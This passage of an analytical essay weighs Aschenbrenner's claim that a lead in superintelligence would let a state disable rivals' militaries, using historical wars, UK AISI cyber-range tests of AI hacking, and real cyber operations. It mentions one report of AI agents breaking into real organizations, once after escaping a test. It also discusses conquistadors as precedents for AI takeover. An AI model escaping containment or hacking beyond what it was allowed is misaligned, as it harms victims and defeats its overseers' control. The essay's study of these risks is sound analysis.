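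Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Biddle asked why the coalition's losses were so low, at less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, while Press asked why the war was so one-sided. Press's question is closer to Aschenbrenner's argument, which requires only a crushing victory with bearable losses. If Press is right that technology alone was sufficient, the Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner much better than it does on Biddle's reading. But both agree that Israel won its lopsided victory in 1967 through superior skill, so it is risky to assume that technology explains a rout.

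Biddle also suspects that Iraq would have done about as badly with American equipment if its troops had used it just as unskillfully. But he still thinks technology matters. An Iraqi army of 2091, he writes, would not lose in the same way to Americans with the weapons of 1991, and "gross inferiority in either era would surely have been disabling". So even Aschenbrenner's most useful critic would expect a lead of a century to be decisive. Experts disagree about whether a lead of 20 or 30 years, which is all the Gulf War comparison offers, would be.

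### Iran's attack on Israel

Aschenbrenner adds a more recent example in parentheses. He writes that Iran launched a "massive attack of 300 missiles" at Israel, and that superior Israeli, American and allied defenses intercepted "99%" of them. The attack took place in April 2024. The Israeli military counted about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, so more than half of the weapons were slow drones rather than missiles.

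The night showed that a technically superior defense can defeat a large attack by a less advanced enemy, but it is not an example of one state disabling another's armed forces, since Iran still had its launchers and remaining missiles the next morning. It is also a poor guide to nuclear war, where a defense that missed one percent of 300 warheads would let three through.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

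Aschenbrenner's oldest examples come from the passage in Situational Awareness about overthrowing the US government, not the chapter on China. He writes that Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards, that Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire with about 300, and that "Alfonso", meaning Afonso de Albuquerque, "conquered the Indian Ocean" with about 1,000 Portuguese. He attributes these conquests to Europe's "technological edge" and greater strategic and diplomatic cunning.

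The count for Cortés is a little low. A college textbook, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, gives him 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon. More importantly, counting only Europeans leaves out Cortés's native allies, many of them enemies of the Aztecs, who made up the great majority of his army. Pizarro reached Peru as the Incas were coming out of a civil war. Disease also contributed much to the Spanish victories. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521 and was as important to the city's fall as Spanish arms and strategy.

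Of these conquests, only Albuquerque's owed nothing to disease, but he too had local forces fighting for him. His was also the most limited, because he seized strategic trading ports rather than the empires behind them. It is the hardest to attribute to technology, because Europe had no obvious general lead in technology over India or the Middle East at the time.

Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the same three men in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2020, four years before Aschenbrenner's essays. He was arguing against the idea that nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. The native allies strengthen that argument, because they show how a small group can use other people's quarrels. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons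 on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more history and had not changed his overall opinion.

Aschenbrenner can make the same defense, since he mentions diplomacy as well as technology. That defense applies to a superintelligence that persuades generals and recruits supporters, but hardly to one that attacks computers from a data center. The conquest of Mexico also took two years, even though the Spanish had horses and cannon and were helped by a smallpox epidemic.

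### From inventions to armies

The armies in these examples won with weapons they already had and knew how to use. Superintelligence would begin as software, and someone would have to turn its designs into equipment. Aschenbrenner accepts that robots could take a few extra years, because engineers have to test them in the physical world and people have to build the first ones before robots can build factories.

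That delay would postpone the leader's advantage without necessarily shrinking it. Suppose a state is two years ahead in superintelligence, and each side needs two years to get its robot factories running. The leader then spends its third and fourth years making progress at ten times the old pace while its rival is still setting up its factories. By the end of the fourth year, the leader's weapons are 20 years ahead, as Aschenbrenner predicts. But the rival has had four years of warning, which it could use to steal the designs or attack the factories.

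Armies also have to learn to use the technology they are given. A 2026 editorial in *Modern War Journal*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, warns that "innovation does not equal advantage". This is only a maxim, but Biddle's simulation supports it. When he let the American formation straggle but kept its technology the same, its losses rose more than tenfold.

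Aschenbrenner's drone swarms and robot armies are a good answer to this. A human army trains each recruit separately, but the owner of a robot army could train one machine and copy its skill to a million others. Superintelligence might then supply both the technology and the skill that Biddle thinks the coalition needed, and it would probably be very good at finding an enemy's mistakes.

Before the Gulf War, some of the best analysts in the United States overestimated the casualties the coalition would suffer. The closest published estimate was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Someone who is sure today that superintelligence would not be decisive could be making the same kind of error. Aschenbrenner also imagines leads of more than 30 years. If the rival never built superintelligence, the gap would widen every year until it became the gross inferiority that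 Biddle considers disabling.

The historical cases make it plausible that a long technological lead would be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons, provided that a century of progress really can fit into a decade. They can't show that it can. Twentieth-century weapons came out of two world wars and decades of factory production as well as research, and nobody knows how much of that a superintelligence could skip. None of the losing sides had nuclear weapons, so the cases also can't show that a lead in conventional weapons would let one state safely attack another that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

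Even the coalition's victory in the Gulf War fell short of the "complete dominance" that Aschenbrenner expects. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, and RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) says the United States ended the war haphazardly.

### What the Gulf War implies for a lead of months

A three-month lead gives a much smaller advantage in this comparison. At ten times the normal pace, three months would bring two and a half years' worth of military progress. If superintelligence compressed the century of progress into five years instead of ten, three months would bring five years' worth. No one attributes the coalition's victory to a gap of that size.

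A short lead could still matter if it happened to include a major breakthrough. In Aschenbrenner's compressed century, the leader would at some point have the atomic bomb while its rival did not. A three-month lead might be enough, but only if the leader could also build the bombs and the means of delivering them in that time.

The historical cases in "Situational Awareness" don't support its claim that a state could defeat its rivals' armed forces by hacking them, without having to build anything. States have used cyber operations in war, but Aschenbrenner doesn't present any of his cases as a victory won by hacking.

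The nearest equivalent in the Gulf War is the coalition's air campaign, which quickly crippled Iraq's air defenses and destroyed key parts of the network through which Iraqi commanders controlled their forces. A successful hack would try to do roughly the same. But the Republican Guard could still fight. More than a month later, several of its divisions moved into new positions to block the American advance, and at 73 Easting they fired back when attacked and counterattacked after dark. The bombing had made them much easier to beat, but the coalition still had to send in tanks. A state that attacked through computer networks a few months after building superintelligence might also have to send in ground forces, using the tanks and soldiers it already had.

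## Whether AI could hack far better than any state does now

Armed forces already defend their computers against other governments' hackers, so the short-lead claim depends on AI hacking far better than those people do. Aschenbrenner asserts that superintelligence would. He says in Situational Awareness that it will find flaws "too subtle for any human to notice", but he offers no evidence about hacking in that passage, and he admits that the error bars on his picture of superintelligence are "extremely large". Little evidence existed in 2024, when the best AI models could barely complete hacking exercises for beginners. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested much more capable models on whole simulated networks.

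### The feats that states have already managed

The series lists real hacking feats in its chapter on the security of AI laboratories. Aschenbrenner (2024) includes the iPhone hacks, which required no click from the owner, and the attack on an air-gapped nuclear program, both of which he also mentioned to Patel. He adds that states "(or less advanced actors)" have altered Google's source code and find dozens of zero-days a year, which go undetected for seven years on average. They have also put trapdoors into encryption schemes, gained access to nuclear power plants, stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, and slipped malicious code into software updates that the government and large technology companies installed.

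As in the interview, he uses these cases to argue that AI laboratories need better security. The list suits that argument because nearly every entry is a break-in or a theft. Some entries are not the work of states. For example, his source for using a computer's noise to steal a password is an academic paper.

The list gives the military claim some support. It shows that careful, wealthy organizations still get hacked, and the seven-year figure suggests that widely used software contains many flaws people have overlooked. A better searcher would presumably find more of them. This is the best evidence in the series for superhuman hacking, although Aschenbrenner doesn't use it that way.

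But of these feats, only the attack on the nuclear program is famous for breaking machinery. A spy wants the victim's computers to keep running, while someone attacking an army wants them to fail at a chosen moment, preferably all at once. States have had many of these abilities for a decade or more, but none is known to have used them to shut down a rival's armed forces. They may lack the skill, which superintelligence could supply. It's also possible that breaking in is the easier part of the job, so that getting better at it would help less.

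Aschenbrenner's advice to the laboratories is also in some tension with his military claim. He wants them to cut their data centers off from outside networks, guard them like the most secure military bases, move researchers into the shielded rooms where American officials handle secrets, and have the National Security Agency keep trying to break in. A security expert told him that China could probably steal a model from even the most determined private company, and that only something close to a government project could push the odds below 10 percent. So he believes that good defenses, largely modeled on the military's own, usually stop the best human hackers. He admits that the government's record is imperfect, and many military systems are much less protected than this. But to shut down a whole military, an AI would have to overcome the measures he recommends.

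### Timed exercises

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured the models' hacking ability since 2023. Its simplest tests are short exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single system. AISI defines the length of an exercise as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on estimates for the rest. A model's "time horizon" is the length of exercise that it would complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, this was 16 minutes.

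In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that two newer models had exceeded both trends. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed the six longest exercises on every attempt. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and AISI had no harder exercises to test the model's limit.

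Six exercises is a small sample, and AISI had timed people on only a few of them. The February trend does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, supports the trend. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

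### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end it. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

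In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's multi-step hacking test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

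More computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven earlier models, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on an attempt produced about the same amount of extra progress, and found no point at which this stopped. A state with large data centers could therefore get more out of a given model than AISI did, though each further gain of that size would take ten times as much computing power.

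AISI describes both targets as "small, undefended enterprise networks". The model started with access to the network, no staff or software tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. These results support the weakest reading of Aschenbrenner's sentence about hacking "any undefended" system, but only for small systems.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The attacker has to gain administrative control of the research part. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review its design. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges for the models to find, but Zero Energy has stronger protection and no planted route for the attacker.

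Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test, a simulation called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that two OpenAI models released that year solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers of runs.

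| Simulated network | Defenses | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None active | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None active | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None active | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None active | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | None active | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
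| Zero Energy | Automatic protection, no responders | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Automatic protection, no responders | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Automatic protection, no responders | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

Of all these tests, Zero Energy comes closest to the claim about flaws that no human would notice. Models on the earlier ranges had to find what experts had hidden, but here they found routes that the builders didn't know about. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's account of how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its other ranges. But a good human team might have found the same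 routes with enough time.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February. The rating is a company's judgment of its own product, and a frightening rating can serve as advertising. But it also had a drawback for OpenAI, which limited access to the model's full hacking ability.

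### What the tests leave out

The Zero Energy result has several weaknesses as evidence about defended networks, most of which AISI points out itself. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had planned, although they still had no passwords. Protective software ran automatically on the machines, but no person or AI was there to watch for intruders and respond. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off, but this matters little here because a government that controlled the model could remove them.

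A real network also has employees who make mistakes, old, undocumented equipment and services that run on other companies' computers. Some of this would make an attack easier. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could get past a capable security team.

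Attackers' actual use of AI in 2026 was less remarkable than the test results. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September onward. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that these attacks exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary attackers could not have done, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy report, describes AI agents that broke into real organizations that year without human direction, in one case after escaping from a test.

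None of this evidence compares AI with a state. AISI measures difficulty by how long one expert would need, while a large intelligence agency has thousands of employees, years to prepare, spies who can carry in a device, and a stock of zero-days. It would have little trouble with a network that one expert could take over in 20 hours. AI has a clearer advantage in the number of attacks it could carry out. At $168 a run, attacking 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million, and no agency has enough skilled people to attack that many at once. So an AI no more skilled than the best human hackers could still do things that no state can do now. It is less clear whether it could stop an army, because an army's most important networks are probably better defended than Zero Energy, and people monitor them.

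### What a lead of a few months is worth in hacking

AISI also tested the hacking ability of the best Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, such open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

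The February doubling time gives a rough idea of what that lag is worth. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(*L*/4.7):

- A lead of 4 months gives 2^0.85, or about 1.8.
- A lead of 7 months gives 2^1.49, or about 2.8.

So when the follower's model can reliably complete exercises that take an expert one hour, the leader's model can complete ones that take an expert roughly 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes. The leader is clearly better, but both sides are doing the same kind of work, and the gap is far smaller than the one between a superintelligence and a helpless army.

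The calculation is only illustrative. It combines a 4.7-month doubling time from the short exercises, on which the two Chinese models were 4 and 5 months behind, with a 7-month lag from the simulated networks, for which AISI has no doubling time. More importantly, the best models had already exceeded the trend when AISI measured the lag, so the real gap was larger than the formula suggests. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the short exercises, but the leaders had Mythos Preview by then. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, while Mythos Preview finished most of its attempts. AISI does not know whether open models will make the same jump.

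If an intelligence explosion made hacking ability grow ten times as fast as in the February trend, that ability would double every two weeks, and a state with a three-month lead would have a time horizon about 80 times its follower's. When the follower's AI could do exercises that take an expert one hour, the leader's could do ones that take an expert two weeks of full-time work. This assumes that hacking speeds up as much as Aschenbrenner expects AI research to, but part of the past improvement came from more computing power, which would not grow ten times as fast. Even so, a factor of 80, unlike a factor of 1.8, is the kind of gap that the short-lead claim needs.

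Time horizons also don't show how hard a particular target is. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra always did. GPT-6.2 Astra made the attack faster and cheaper but could not improve on a perfect success rate. A lead in hacking is therefore worth most when the leader's AI can break through the rival's defenses but the rival's own AI could not. If the defenses are much weaker, both sides can break into each other's systems, and the leader gains little from being ahead.

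### Whether attack or defense gains more

A military can use AI to find flaws in its own software before an enemy does. AISI tried this on its own systems with several leading models, and each found something worth fixing. The British government has also been testing such models to defend its departments. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes that work and cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in real ones.

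There are good reasons to expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers. They have the source code and the plans of the network, which an attacker usually has to steal or guess. They can let an AI attack a copy of the system for months without raising an alarm. Once they repair a flaw, no attacker can use it, however smart. They can also watch their network and disconnect a machine that behaves strangely, so an intruder has to stay hidden as well as get in.

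Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to spend "human-decades (or more) checking and rechecking every line of code" for errors. He uses this to explain why AI research would speed up, but it is also an argument for the defense, because a rival a few months behind could have its own AI check its military software in the same way.

One argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. Flaws also take longer to repair than to find, because someone has to write the fix, make sure it doesn't break anything else and install it on every affected machine. Haigh advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. That would be hard for a company and much harder for a navy with ships at sea.

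Old equipment makes this worse. In ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell says that older operational systems may be hard to repair or unable to run modern protection. Haigh advises taking systems offline if their owners can't repair or monitor them, but an air force can't switch off an old radar network that it needs every day. Isolated systems are harder to attack but also harder to repair, because someone has to bring each update to them by hand.

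An invented example shows how much slow repair matters. Suppose a military's software contains 1,000 flaws. The leader's AI can find 990 of them, and the rival's slightly weaker AI can find 950 of those. If the rival quickly repairs everything it finds, the leader can use only the 40 flaws that the rival's AI missed, so the rival's exposure depends on the difference between the two AIs. If repair is slow and the rival fixes only half of what it finds, the leader can use 515. The rival already knows about 475 of these, so it is badly exposed even to an attacker whose AI is no better than its own.

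Even 40 flaws may be too many, since one can be enough to get in. But to reach a particular radar or command post, an attacker usually needs several flaws that work together, and removing most flaws eliminates many of the possible combinations.

The timing of a race favors the attacker. AISI describes the months before open models catch up as a chance for defenders to prepare, because defenders can already use the best closed models. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the attacker keeps the best model secret, so the rival gets AI of the same quality only after the attacker has had months to use it. The rival can still start repairing flaws early with weaker AI, and the attacker can't use any flaw repaired before its breakthrough. Given enough years, the rival could also replace its oldest software. A military that has done neither when the intelligence explosion begins would be in the worst position,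 because AI would be finding flaws much faster while sailors and technicians installed repairs at the same speed as before.

The largest gap in the evidence is still how well an AI could hide from defenders who also have good AI. AISI announced in April 2026 that it would build networks with monitoring and real-time response to attacks, but no one was trying to stop the Astra models when they got into Zero Energy in the autumn.

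## From breaking into networks to disabling an army

Even if an AI could break into every network it reached, that alone would not stop an army from fighting. Soldiers already lose computers to power cuts and faulty updates in peacetime, and they carry on with radios, paper maps and the orders they have. Aschenbrenner does not explain how access to an enemy's computers would reduce the enemy's ability to fight.

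### What a disabling attack requires

An attacker would have to do at least the six things in the table. Greater intelligence would help with all of them, but some parts depend on physical access, secret information or time.

| Requirement | Where greater intelligence would help | What it could not replace |
|---|---|---|
| Know which systems the force depends on | Piecing together manuals, purchase records and intercepted messages | Facts that exist only on closed networks or in people's heads |
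| Reach those systems | Finding flaws, deceiving employees | A person or device to carry code across an air gap |
| Stay unnoticed | Imitating normal activity | Luck, while inspections and routine updates continue |
| Cause the right failure | Designing the attack and rehearsing it on a copy | The exact versions and settings of the equipment |
| Strike many places at once | Running thousands of operations in parallel | A way into each site, including equipment that is switched off |
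| Keep the force disabled | Destroying software and obstructing repairs | Troops and aircraft ready to exploit the gap |

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, points out in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers can affect only what computers control. That excludes equipment such as rifles and field telephones. He adds that a spy who meets a locked door can break it down or blackmail someone with a key, while a hacker whose code fails has no such option.

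The more systems an attacker compromises, the harder it is to stay hidden. Suppose an attacker hides code in 200 military systems, and the owner has a 1 percent chance each month of finding it in any given system. The chance that none of it is found is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, after one month and 0.2 percent after three. If better concealment cut the monthly risk to 0.01 percent per system, the chance after three months would be 94 percent. Secrecy therefore depends heavily on how much superintelligence could improve concealment against defenders who also have good AI. One discovery would not necessarily expose the rest, but it might if the attacker used the same code everywhere.

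The attack also has to work in many places. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling each of 100 air-defense batteries, and each outcome is independent of the others, it should expect five to keep working and has less than a 1 percent chance of disabling them all. Five batteries probably wouldn't protect a country from a large air force, but the same failure rate against nuclear missiles could be catastrophic for the attacker.

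### Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine

Stuxnet met most of these requirements at one site. It crossed an air gap, made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds and showed their operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it ruined about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced. The delay to Iran's nuclear program mattered, but the attack did not reduce the Iranian army's ability to fight. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that the operation took five years to develop. The code also spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010.

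Maschmeyer thinks such problems are typical. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, the secret exploitation of weaknesses in an adversary's systems, and argues that it involves a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it hits. Control is how far the attacker can direct the hacked system and the effects of interfering with it.

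An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Hitting more targets raises the risk of discovery, and a precise attack takes longer or reaches fewer targets. Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximize at most two of speed, scale and precision, and must sacrifice much of the third. He allows for "unicorn" cases in which hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky.

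His evidence comes from five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers failed four days before the vote | Up to 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power | 75 minutes |
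| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine stopped working | Permanent loss of data |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims in four countries | Temporary |

These operations hit civilian targets, and none of them disabled any part of Ukraine's army. Maschmeyer cites research that found hacking irrelevant to the fighting in the Donbas and the seizure of Crimea.

The power cuts show how much work remained after the hackers got in. They entered the power companies' office networks in 2014, when an employee opened an attachment to an email about Ukraine's railways. They needed another five months to reach the systems that control the grid and 14 more to learn how to operate them. They then disconnected about 30 substations, jammed the companies' telephone lines and erased data to slow the repair. Employees restored power within six hours by switching to manual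 control. The hackers had been lucky to get that far, because all the companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier and none had acted.

For the 2016 attack, the same group wrote code that could have caused lasting physical damage. But the hackers hadn't noticed that the equipment reversed the order of network addresses, so their commands never reached it.

NotPetya is better evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim. The hackers hid destructive code in an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software, and it then spread by itself. The attack took only six months to prepare and cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of its GDP that year. It also reached 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. Maschmeyer counts this as a loss of control, but a state trying to win a war in a few weeks might accept it.

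Five operations, four of them by one group, cannot establish a general law. Some of the preparation times are also hard to interpret. Maschmeyer says BadRabbit took 12 months partly because the hackers were trying to avoid NotPetya's mistakes, but by his own dates they began BadRabbit three months before NotPetya. None of the cases tested his prediction that greater speed reduces both intensity and control. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of hacking's usefulness ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that hacking tends to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. Few goals could be more important or urgent than disabling a rival's armed forces before the rival catches up in AI.

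### Viasat and the full-scale war

About an hour before Russia's ground assault on Ukraine in February 2022, hackers broke into the management network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's army used the service for communications, and Western governments later linked the hackers to Russia. The hackers sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems, many of them outside Ukraine. German operators lost the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat had to ship almost 30,000 replacement modems.

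The attack was fast, widespread and timed to help an army, and many customers lost service for weeks. Yet Ukrainian forces kept fighting and stopped the advance on Kyiv. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later said that the satellite link had been a backup, so the harm was smaller than people assumed. Starlink terminals soon gave Ukrainian units another connection.

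For several days in December 2023, hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said that the hackers had been in the network since at least May, and that the attack had little effect on the army because the army did not rely on civilian mobile service. In both cases, the hackers succeeded against the network they attacked, but Ukrainian soldiers used a different one.

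### The blackout in Caracas

On January 3, 2026, American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas during a partial blackout. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects", according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). Unnamed officials later told the New York Times that hackers had cut the power and disrupted air-defense radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Fortune (2026) ruled out bombed towers and severed lines as the cause.

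The visible damage makes it hard to accept that hacking cut the power. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and fires at three substations. Experts who saw the pictures thought this damage alone could explain the outages. When the article appeared, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed that hacking caused them.

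Even the length and extent of the blackout are uncertain. Goodin (2026), in *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, cites a New York Times report that most of Caracas lost power for a few minutes, while some neighborhoods near the military base lost it for three days. Forbes, also citing the Times, reported that the area around the base lost power for more than 24 hours. A Venezuelan systems engineer told CyberScoop that very few areas lost power at all.

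Venezuela's government had made the opposite mistake in 2019 by blaming a national blackout on an American cyberattack. Most experts attributed the blackout to decaying infrastructure, according to *Layered Ambiguity*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute.

Hacking may still have helped in 2026. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that hacking might have briefly disabled equipment before missiles destroyed it. He considered the grid an easy target, but thought that choosing the cyber targets had probably taken months, compared with days for the physical ones.

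DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says* that Michael Ellis, a CIA deputy director, later praised the "flawless intelligence picture" the agency's hackers had provided. Such information helps soldiers find their target but does not disable the defenders. Soldiers still had to fly into Caracas and seize Maduro.

### Iran's defenses and its missiles

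The closest case to Aschenbrenner's idea came in June 2025, when American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites. According to Mail.ru's *TR*, a Russian summary of reporting by The Record, Cyber Command helped prevent Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at the planes. A source said the Americans had found a weak spot through which they could disrupt the whole system. If this is right, a single hack kept weapons from firing during the strikes.

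But officials did not say which device they had attacked, and Israel had already spent nine days bombing Iran's air defenses. Outsiders can't tell how many missiles Iran would have fired without the hack. Another American source told The Record that such operations are extremely difficult, because the attacker has to find a critical weakness. Erica Lonergan, a researcher on cyber conflict, warned against drawing far-reaching conclusions about a confrontation with China.

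The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Two days later, Caine said that Cyber Command had been among the "first movers" and had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* attributes this claim to him and notes that in Venezuela and Ukraine, hacking mattered most at the start of a campaign. Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران* describes cyberattacks that took Iranian news agencies offline. Internet traffic in Iran fell to 4 percent of normal, although Iran's government has itself cut the connection in past crises.

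Iran nevertheless fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. After a month of war, it had hit radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at American bases in five countries, according to Scanlon's *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026). In November, Political Wire's *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026) quoted the Wall Street Journal's description of a war that "grinds on", with Iran's own hackers growing more aggressive.

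Iran's forces could still fight after losing communications, sensors and senior leaders to a combination of hacking and bombing. An attacker who relied on hacking alone to disable an army would have to do far more harm with it than the United States apparently did. Iran's forces might have done more damage without the hacking, though, and their resistance doesn't test what superintelligence could do.

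General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told senators in April that his forces had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to *US cyber, special Operations, central to modern war* (2026). He named the Venezuelan and Iranian campaigns as examples of hacking and physical attack "working seamlessly". Outsiders cannot calculate from the number of missions how much any enemy lost.

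### How superintelligence could change the trade-off

Maschmeyer's trade-off applies when everything else stays equal, including the attacker's skill. A more skillful attacker could act faster, do more damage and keep better control at the same time. Several failures in Ukraine were ordinary human mistakes. In 2014 the hackers overlooked the election commission's backups, and in 2016 they sent commands to the wrong addresses. A superintelligence that could rehearse an attack on an accurate copy of the target would probably have caught such errors.

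A superintelligence would also learn faster than human hackers. Hackers spent 14 months learning to run a power grid, but an AI that had read every manual might do it in days. And since it could study thousands of targets in parallel, adding targets would slow it less than it would slow a human team.

Maschmeyer briefly considers AI at the end of his article. He expects it to help attackers map networks and keep control of code that spreads widely, but also to help defenders detect intruders, and he concludes that the trade-off will probably remain. He was writing in 2021 about AI far less capable than superintelligence. If the leader's AI were much better than the rival's, the rival's detection might not improve as much as the leader's attacks.

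Secrecy would also remain difficult because the attacker does not control what the defender does. An officer may replace a computer because it is old, or keep a radar switched off until war begins. During the NotPetya operation, the accounting company released a clean update days before the attack, apparently to the hackers' surprise. Superintelligence could plan for many such events, but it would still have to learn about them in time.

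Maschmeyer thinks that hacking would usually shift the balance of power only slightly, even in ideal conditions. According to Lawfare's review of his later book, he thinks it is often less effective than older forms of subversion. He sees more use for hacking between closely matched nuclear powers such as the United States and China, where open war would be too dangerous and a small gain could matter. Aschenbrenner has roughly this rivalry in mind but expects a much larger gain.

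### Air gaps and shared software

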